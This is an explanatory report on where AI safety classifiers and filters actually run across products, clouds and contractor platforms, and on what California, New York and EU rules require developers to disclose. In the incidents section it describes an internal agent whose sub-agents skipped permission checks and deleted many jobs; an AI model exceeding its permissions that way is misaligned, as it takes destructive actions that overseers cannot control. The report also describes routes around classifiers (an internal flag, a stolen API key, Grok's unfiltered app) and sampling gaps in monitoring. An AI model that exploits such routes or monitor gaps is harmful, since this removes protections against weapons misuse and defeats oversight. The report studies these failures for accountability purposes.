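Google also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, which can differ from Anthropic's. The Google-managed list still includes Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, marked as deprecated. A customer who uses this model needs its 2025 system card and can't assume that Anthropic's statements about safeguards on newer models apply to it.

### Relaxing the cyber filters through a cloud

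Anthropic names only "approved partners" when it lists where Mythos is available, but its *Cyber Verification Program* page names specific cloud services. Approved organizations can use all three of the program's access levels on Claude Platform on AWS, both Google Cloud services and Foundry. The levels, in place since October 6, are for defenders, professional attack testers, and testing critical systems such as power grids. The page also gives entry criteria, such as background checks for the attack testers.

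The program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, and its effect on privacy depends on the cloud provider. On the Google-managed service, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. A customer who chose that service to keep its data inside Google Cloud would have to give up some of that protection to get the relaxed safeguards.

Anthropic normally requires human review of flagged traffic in this program, but says that Bedrock "doesn't yet support" such review. For now, it therefore admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from data retention. Anthropic has vetted these organizations, but their real-time blocks are looser and no record is stored for anyone to review.

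Anthropic's statement appears to contradict AWS's documentation, which says AWS staff may review flagged traffic. The two companies are probably describing different models. AWS mentions human review only for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while the verification program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. One of the pages could instead be out of date. A customer who needs looser filters on Bedrock should ask about the exact model.

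Even approved customers can have requests blocked, and on a cloud platform it can be hard to tell what blocked them. AWS tells public-sector customers that restrictions can come from the model, the developer's usage policy or Bedrock's own protections. It acknowledges that these mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as a police analyst's need to read threatening messages.

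### Comparing the endpoints directly

The most direct way to check whether a partner's endpoint behaves as documented is to send the same prompts to it and to the developer's API and compare the answers. For Fable, the tester would need to turn off fallback on both. On Azure, the tester would also need to record the filter settings and the interface used. The tester should report classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

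Such a test would need roughly 430 prompts per endpoint to reliably tell a 95% block rate from a 90% one, by the standard formula for comparing two independent rates. Using the same prompts on both endpoints would reduce the number somewhat. A much smaller set could still reveal a missing classifier, because the block rate would fall sharply. The test would do little to verify later review or account suspension, which are not visible in an ordinary answer.

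### A framework for dividing responsibility

On May 26, 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, approved a framework for dividing these duties. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its main principle is that exactly one party should be accountable for each activity. The coalition wants to prevent a common dispute after failures, in which the developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer and the application's builders blame the model.

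The framework distinguishes being accountable, which normally means answering for the result, from being responsible, which means doing the work.

| Activity | Who is accountable | Role of the cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Model developer | Support |
| Model safety and security systems | Model developer | Support |
| Safety systems in an application | Application developer | Support |
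| Computing infrastructure | Cloud company | Accountable |
| Identity and access management | The organization using the system | Responsible |

The coalition gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a company's chatbot. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting its known weaknesses in the model card. The cloud company must keep customers' systems isolated from one another. The application developer should have checked inputs and limited the chatbot's access to data, and the company that deployed it should have decided which data the chatbot could reach.

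The framework would make Anthropic accountable for Fable's classifiers on Bedrock. A good argument for this is that Anthropic trains the model, knows its dangerous capabilities best and decides what the classifiers should block. But Anthropic can't enter the servers or read the traffic, so it would be accountable for a safeguard it can't directly check. AWS could provide much of the missing information without sharing any prompts, by regularly reporting which classifier version is running and how often it blocks requests.

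The framework also assigns filtering less clearly than its main principle suggests. It makes the organization using the system responsible for content filtering, which fits Microsoft's adjustable filters but not Anthropic's classifiers, which an ordinary customer can't configure. Elsewhere, it assigns safety monitoring of outputs to whoever serves the model, which on Bedrock is AWS. It names Bedrock as an example of a managed platform whose provider supplies "basic guardrails", but "provider" there covers both the cloud company and the model's developer. The two companies would still have to settle in their contract who runs each filter.

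The coalition expects model cards to cover a model's origins, benchmarks, intended use and known weaknesses. For models sold through several clouds, developers could add a list of which safeguards run on each platform and who operates them. They already have most of that information because they have to negotiate these arrangements with each cloud company before the model goes on sale.

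## Cases where actual coverage was checked

Developers can be wrong about where their own safeguards run. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had never covered the contractors who help train its models. Earlier that year, X announced limits on image editing with xAI's Grok, but reporters who tested different ways of accessing Grok found that the limits applied to only some of them.

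### 50,000 contractors outside the filter

The contractors rate the models' answers on human feedback platforms, which aren't products and which no customer uses.

Anthropic introduced the classifiers in May 2025, but none of the traffic from these platforms passed through them until April 2026, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, roughly five times as many people as Anthropic had deliberately exempted outside government by February, even counting the largest exempt customer's full allowance. They generated around 133 million exchanges.

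The cause was a flag, a marker on a request that determines how the system treats it. Anthropic meant this flag only for internal use, presumably because its own staff sometimes need unfiltered answers, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers could find dangerous requests only by going back to the raw transcripts.

ai.rud.is calls this an eleven-month "classifier outage", but that makes it sound as if something had been working and then broke. The classifiers were missing from these platforms from the start, so an alarm that watched for sudden changes would have had nothing to detect. A count of classifier flags for each platform might have exposed the problem. Some contractors had the job of trying to elicit harmful answers, so a total of zero should have looked suspicious.

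Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the first of Anthropic's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons and covers individuals and small groups with limited resources. Anthropic added in a footnote that a vendor could probably have hired such a person, for instance as a red teamer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, which are far more useful to an attacker than a fixed set of answers to rate.

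The models' trained refusals would have given some protection, but probably not much against a determined person. Anthropic wrote in February that, without classifiers, many widely known jailbreaks get around the refusals of most current models.

### What the review of the transcripts found

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check for harmful biological content in every message people sent through the platforms during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

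| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

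This is good evidence for the 62 transcripts, provided that Sonnet 5 flagged what it should have. It is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts because, as Anthropic's footnote implies, red-teaming would have been the best cover for a contractor who wanted real help with a weapon, since the job was to ask for such help. Finding nothing concerning in a random 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with as many as about 34 concerning ones in the full set. There may well have been none, but staff could have found out by reading the other 348.

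The argument from short conversations depends on Anthropic's assumption in the February report that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread a project over many short conversations. Sonnet 5 would probably have flagged some of these, unless each looked harmless by itself.

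The assumption is also open to dispute. thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, in which case a single conversation could help a great deal. Anthropic had conceded in February that it wasn't confident about this, though it still expected attackers to benefit far more from sustained help.

In a separate incident on the data-labeling vendors' systems, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April 2026. For about two weeks, the models included Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't get any model weights or customer data.

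Both groups of contractors reached a model that had no classifier, without having to defeat one. From this, thezvi concludes that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found a route around them rather than a jailbreak that worked on them.

### The February report's "all surfaces"

In its February 2026 report, while the gap was still open, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers "monitor model inputs and outputs in real time" and block dangerous information. That passage named no products or platforms. A later passage listed the customers with exemptions and gave a rough total for the smaller ones. Readers could reasonably conclude that everyone not on the list had the classifiers.

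Anthropic corrected this in its August report, writing that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted by The Next Web. It also raised the February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low". The February models had not changed, but Anthropic had learned that one of its main safeguards covered fewer people than it had thought.

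It would be too simple to say that Anthropic had made a universal claim without checking anything. The February report describes two kinds of check:

- Anthropic periodically made an inventory of its deployed models "across different surfaces" and assessed whether it could still provide the safeguards on each.
- It regularly sent identical test prompts to AWS, Google Cloud and its own first-party environment to verify that the same content "is blocked across all surfaces".

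In the second check, "all surfaces" apparently meant three environments, which did not include the contractor platforms. Even a test of Anthropic's own environment would have missed the gap if the test prompts lacked the internal-use flag, because that flag turned the blocking off.

The gap therefore probably came from how Anthropic defined a surface. A company that starts its inventory from a list of products will include the API, the apps and the cloud partners, but it can easily leave out contractors because they aren't customers. If it instead starts from the requests that reach its model servers and traces each to its source, it will find every platform that sends traffic, including any it hadn't considered a surface. The contractor platforms had 133 million exchanges, so they would have been hard to overlook with this method.

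Anthropic's safety standard had the same gap. The company recommends that the industry make a strong argument that people won't become much more dangerous through "their usage of product surfaces" or the theft of model weights, and in February it judged that it met this recommendation itself. On an ordinary reading, that wording doesn't cover someone who joins a labeling vendor to get answers from an unfiltered model.

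In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic said it would treat a period when classifiers stopped working as somewhat worse than one in which a highly effective universal jailbreak was publicly available. It had earlier estimated that such jailbreaks would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. The classifiers were missing from the contractor platforms every day for eleven months. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because anyone can use a public jailbreak, while only the contractors could use these platforms.

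The February sentence was probably still accurate for most customers, since nothing in the accounts of the August report suggests that the gap affected claude.ai, the API or the cloud partners. A universal claim can therefore be reliable for the products and endpoints its writers had in mind but wrong about one they forgot. The same caution applies to "screening all traffic" in the September card for Fable 5.1, although Anthropic wrote that phrase after finding this gap, which gave it reason to look for others.

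### Other gaps in the August report

Finding this gap made Anthropic think it more likely that there were others it didn't know about, The Next Web reported. That seems right, and the August report contains some smaller examples. According to ai.rud.is, a bug weakened one of the defenses against distillation on a single surface for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an internal agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff noticed the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

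Anthropic states the scope of its internal monitoring much more precisely than the scope of its classifiers. It uses Claude models to check its staff's AI traffic for signs of misaligned behavior, and it reports what share of that traffic the models check.

| Internal traffic, for most staff | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended thinking from common agent software | Answer | All |
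| Other answers with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Answer | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and answer | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | Prompt and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A reader can use these figures to estimate the chance of detection. If an agent took 100 actions in the 0.2% category and the system sampled each action independently, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of checking at least one. A reader told only that the actions were "monitored" would expect a chance much closer to certainty.

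Anthropic's report also has a section on the "important limitations" of this monitoring. The public version leaves out the most serious weaknesses Anthropic knows of, which is sensible if future models may read it. A staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's word for most of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can now request an external review of the risk reports, but it did not request one for this report. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such disclosures is weak evidence that rivals' coverage is better,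 because Anthropic also had nothing to report until it discovered the problem.

### Grok's first restriction covered replies on X

Anyone with an account could test Grok's image restrictions by uploading a picture and checking the output, but outsiders could not have tested Anthropic's contractor platforms.

In early January 2026, xAI faced widespread condemnation because people were using Grok on X to make sexualized images of real women and children without their consent. On January 9, Grok began telling users on X that image generation and editing "are currently limited to paying subscribers". The message didn't specify a product, so it seemed to apply to Grok everywhere.

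Fortune (2026) reported that the vast majority of users could no longer use Grok's image generation feature. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), published the same day, specified that the restriction applied on X and that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription.

The Verge (2026) found that the restriction applied only when someone asked for an image by replying to the Grok account in a public thread. Free users could still edit any picture on X with the "Edit image" button on the desktop site, or by pressing and holding the picture in the app. They could also use the Grok tab within X.

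Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* confirmed that unsubscribed users could still edit images with Grok. It noted that images made this way stay out of the public feed, so X had mainly stopped Grok itself from posting harmful images. X declined to tell Ars Technica whether it was working to close the other routes to free image editing.

### The second restriction and the standalone app

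On January 14, X's safety account announced stronger measures, which differed in scope.

| Measure | Where it applied | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account on X | All users, including subscribers |
| Image creation and editing for subscribers only | The Grok account on X | Free users |
| No images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | The Grok account and "Grok in X", where such images are illegal | All users in those places |

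This was a much better scope statement than the one on January 9 because it named the surfaces it covered. It omitted the standalone app and website, as Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times, but a casual reader could miss this because the product on X and the separate app have the same name. On the same day, Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation", according to TechSpot (2026). He did not specify which Grok product he meant.

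WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that some safety measures appeared to be in place for Grok on X, but that the standalone app and website could still produce "undressing" images. WIRED's reporters used free accounts on Grok's website in the UK and the US to remove the clothing from two images of men, with no apparent restrictions.

Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, ran multiple tests outside X and got similar results. Bouchaud told WIRED, "We can generate nudity in ways that Grok on X cannot." In one test, Bouchaud gave Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, a picture of a person who appeared to be a woman and asked it to show the person in a bikini, which it did.

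The UK result is the most informative because the UK was one of the places where X said it would block such images to comply with the law. The same law applied to Grok's website, but the announced block covered only X. A British user refused on X could try again for free on Grok's website.

Bouchaud made a plain request, and WIRED's reporters found no restriction that took a trick to get past. X and Musk's explanations don't account for these results well, since they blamed the problems on what users asked for and on adversarial prompts that made Grok behave unexpectedly.

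The tests were small, and they don't show how often the standalone app would have refused. Some users told WIRED that they could no longer make images they had made before, so xAI may have been adding filters there gradually or applying them inconsistently. Two edited pictures were enough to show that the website didn't reliably block such requests, but testers would have needed many attempts with different pictures and wording, repeated on every route to Grok, to show that a filter worked.

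## What laws and codes require developers to say about scope

Neither California nor New York requires AI developers to publish which safeguards run on which products. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should report something similar, but to a regulator. When a public system card names the products and endpoints a safeguard covers, that disclosure is usually voluntary.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
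|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Public documents | Safety framework and transparency report | The same | Summaries, where necessary |
| Documents for the regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus ownership and contact details | Full framework and model report |
| What triggers a report | A new or substantially modified model | The same | Placing a model on the market |
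| Safeguards listed by product | No | No | By model version, for the regulator only |

### SB 53 and the model's release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies have extra duties if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must cover the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A developer can comply by publishing a system card that includes all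 this information.

So a developer must list the languages a model supports, but need not list the products that offer it. The developer could include filters among the "other steps", but need not say where they run. The words "generally applicable" also suggest that it can leave out exemptions for particular customers, such as the life sciences company that could use up to 10,000 exemptions.

SB 53 ties the duty to report to the model, and deployment mainly determines when the report is due. GPT-6 Astra became generally available on Amazon Bedrock five days after OpenAI published the model's card. Selling the model through Bedrock is a form of deployment, but on an ordinary reading SB 53 didn't require a new report, because adding a cloud doesn't make the model new. AWS had no duty to report on Astra either, because it didn't train the model.

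California's law also has two exclusions that affect cases described earlier. Its definition of "deploy" leaves out giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so it probably doesn't cover the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which could exclude much of what Claude Gov does.

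Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law doesn't require them to say where a filter runs, so they can leave that out without redacting anything or explaining the omission.

SB 53 also lets the state penalize a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that its Frontier Compliance Framework is its framework for SB 53, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A promise about coverage that appears only in the voluntary policy is therefore harder to enforce, although the law's rule on misleading statements could still apply to it.

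### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act to follow California's law closely and moved its effective date to January 1, 2027. The two states require identical transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical too, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Developers may therefore have to write more about their safeguards in their New York frameworks, though they still don't have to name products.

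Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its products.

The New York State Senate gave this office the power to consider additional publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could probably use that power to require a list of safeguards by product without new legislation. California has no equally direct route. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

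Other states may pass similar laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### The report that goes to the EU's AI Office

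The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread widely. Developers who sign it agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, normally by the time they put a model on the market.

The code's definition of "model" makes this report much more useful for questions of scope than the one SB 53 requires. Under that definition, one model can have many versions, including versions with different tools or safeguards. Signatories must describe the versions they sell or use, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations". A signatory in Anthropic's position would therefore have to explain how the safeguards on Fable and Mythos differ, even though the two have identical weights.

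The definition covers versions in use as well as those on sale, and it specifically mentions versions with few or no safeguards, so it arguably includes the unfiltered Claude on the contractors' platforms. If one cloud had an older biology classifier than claude.ai, Claude on that cloud could also count as a different version. But the code doesn't mention surfaces, so a developer might group several of them under one version and describe only the usual safeguards.

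The public gets much less than the AI Office does.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in safeguards between versions | Required | Not specifically required |
| Safeguards in place | All of them, with their limitations | A high-level description |
| Risk with safeguards and with the model at full capability | A comparison of the two | A high-level description of the results |
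| Test results | All relevant results, compared across versions and settings | A high-level description of the results |
| Examples of the model's answers | At least five random samples from each relevant test | Not required |
| System prompt | Required | Not required |

Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require them to explain what kind of material they removed.

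If a public card describes a filter without naming any products, an outsider can't check whether the developer gave the AI Office a fuller account or whether the AI Office noticed a gap. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this confidential, since a list of unfiltered endpoints would help attackers. But many of the details in the Model Report, such as which ordinary products have a classifier, would be fairly safe to publish.

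Companies that build on a model have somewhat better access to information. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, another part of the code, commits signatories to give these companies, on request, the information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The developer of a tutoring app could reasonably ask which filters run on the API, although the signatory could withhold trade secrets. The app's users have no similar right under the code.

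The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office can obtain access to models and require corrective measures, but prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". The office could use that access to send the same prompts to several endpoints. If this revealed a missing filter and the developer fixed it during a dialogue, the public might never hear about it.

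### When a safety claim is misleading

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. New York has the same rules.

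General consumer protection law covers many more subjects. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and to affect their decisions. State attorneys general enforce similar laws.

| | SB 53 | FTC deception standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework | Any claim likely to affect a customer's decisions |
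| Honest mistakes | Excused if the statement was also reasonable | Generally no defense |
| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general | The FTC |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Depends on the type of case |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. New York will allow up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

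### An invented example

Suppose a large developer called Larch Labs sells a model, Larch, through its own app and an API. Its system card states, "Larch blocks requests for help with biological weapons." The classifier that blocks these requests runs only in the app. When testers send 1,000 forbidden requests to each, the app answers 20 and the API, which relies only on Larch's trained refusals, answers 300.

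To win under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to establish several things:

1. **The sentence concerns catastrophic risk.** This is easy, because the law's definition includes expert-level help with biological weapons. A similar sentence about sexualized images, the subject of the Grok dispute, would fall outside SB 53.
2. **It is false or misleading.** The 300 answers show that Larch doesn't reliably block these requests on the API. The state would also have to show that readers would take "Larch" to include the API, which seems likely if the card covers a model that the company sells there.
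3. **The error is material.** SB 53 doesn't define the word. But the API answered 15 times as many forbidden requests as the app, and a regulator or a business customer would probably want to know that.
4. **The good-faith exception doesn't apply.** Messages showing that the card's writers knew the API had no classifier would be strong evidence. The law doesn't specify which side has to prove good faith.

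A consumer protection case would depend more on who read the card. App users got the filter the card described, so their claim would be weak. API customers would have a stronger claim, especially if they relied on the sentence when deciding not to build their own filter. They wouldn't need to show that Larch Labs meant to deceive them.

Larch Labs' best defense would be that it had told readers where the classifier ran. If the card linked to an API guide that stated "this endpoint has no biology classifier", the company could argue that a professional developer would have read it. The defense would be stronger if the explanation were next to the claim. A correction on a separate help page that few customers visit may not cure a misleading sentence in the card.

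The company could also argue that "blocks" included trained refusals, which stopped 70% of the requests on the API. This defense is weaker, because few readers would expect a model that "blocks" bioweapons requests to answer 30% of them.

The company would find it hard to show good faith if it had deliberately left the classifier off the API. Good faith would be easier to show if it had checked its products and missed one route, as Anthropic had before it corrected its February 2026 risk rating. Even then, a court could ask whether the check was thorough enough to make the statement reasonable.

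Larch Labs could have avoided the problem by writing, "In the Larch app, a classifier blocks requests for help with biological weapons." But the rules also give its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer language, because a claim about "many of our products" is harder to prove false than one that names three products. A rule against misleading statements may therefore make some cards less informative unless developers also have a duty to name products.

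### Complaints and lawsuits so far

No known enforcement action, regulator's guidance or formal complaint from 2025 or 2026 depended on which product a safety claim covered, though a few disputes come close.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that the model had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute was about when OpenAI needed the safeguards, not where they had to run, but it shows how a developer can defend itself by pointing to unclear language that it wrote.

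The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The suit is based partly on the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Because the allegation is about a named product, the court may not have to decide what a claim about "the model" covers.

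California's case against OpenAI concerns development and testing. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced in September that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that included an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued in November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the allegations include "deceptive safety claims".

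SB 53 may play only a small part in that case. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the OpenAI hack. The court could still have to decide whether OpenAI's public claims about its safeguards also applied to models running in its own tests. A reader could easily assume that they did, just as readers of Anthropic's February report could assume that its classifiers covered contractors.

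### Templates and indexes

Existing disclosure templates tend to cover products and safeguards separately. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories of the EU code can use, has a row for distribution channels. Developers list there each way they offer the model in the EU, such as an API or a subscription, and the level of access it provides. The form has no row for the safeguards on each channel.

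The AI Office gets its portion of the completed form on request, and companies that build on the model get a version that lists the channels open to them. Taylor Wessing notes that the AI Act itself requires developers to tell these companies about a model's "methods of distribution". The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information, so the public doesn't automatically see it.

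The 2023 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclosed their distribution channels and whether they described their safeguards. A developer could earn both points without disclosing which safeguards ran on which channel.

A better template could put channels and safeguards in one table. For each product or endpoint, it could list the default filters, who operates them, who can turn them off, and when someone last tested them. This would add about a page, even to a short model card like Google's.

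The main objection is that the table would direct attackers to the least protected endpoint. That is a good reason to withhold a newly discovered gap until the developer has fixed it, but a weaker reason to hide ordinary differences between products. Attackers can find many of those differences by sending the same request to each product, as reporters did with Grok within days. A developer could publish the default safeguards and give regulators the details of temporary gaps, which the EU's two-document system already makes possible.
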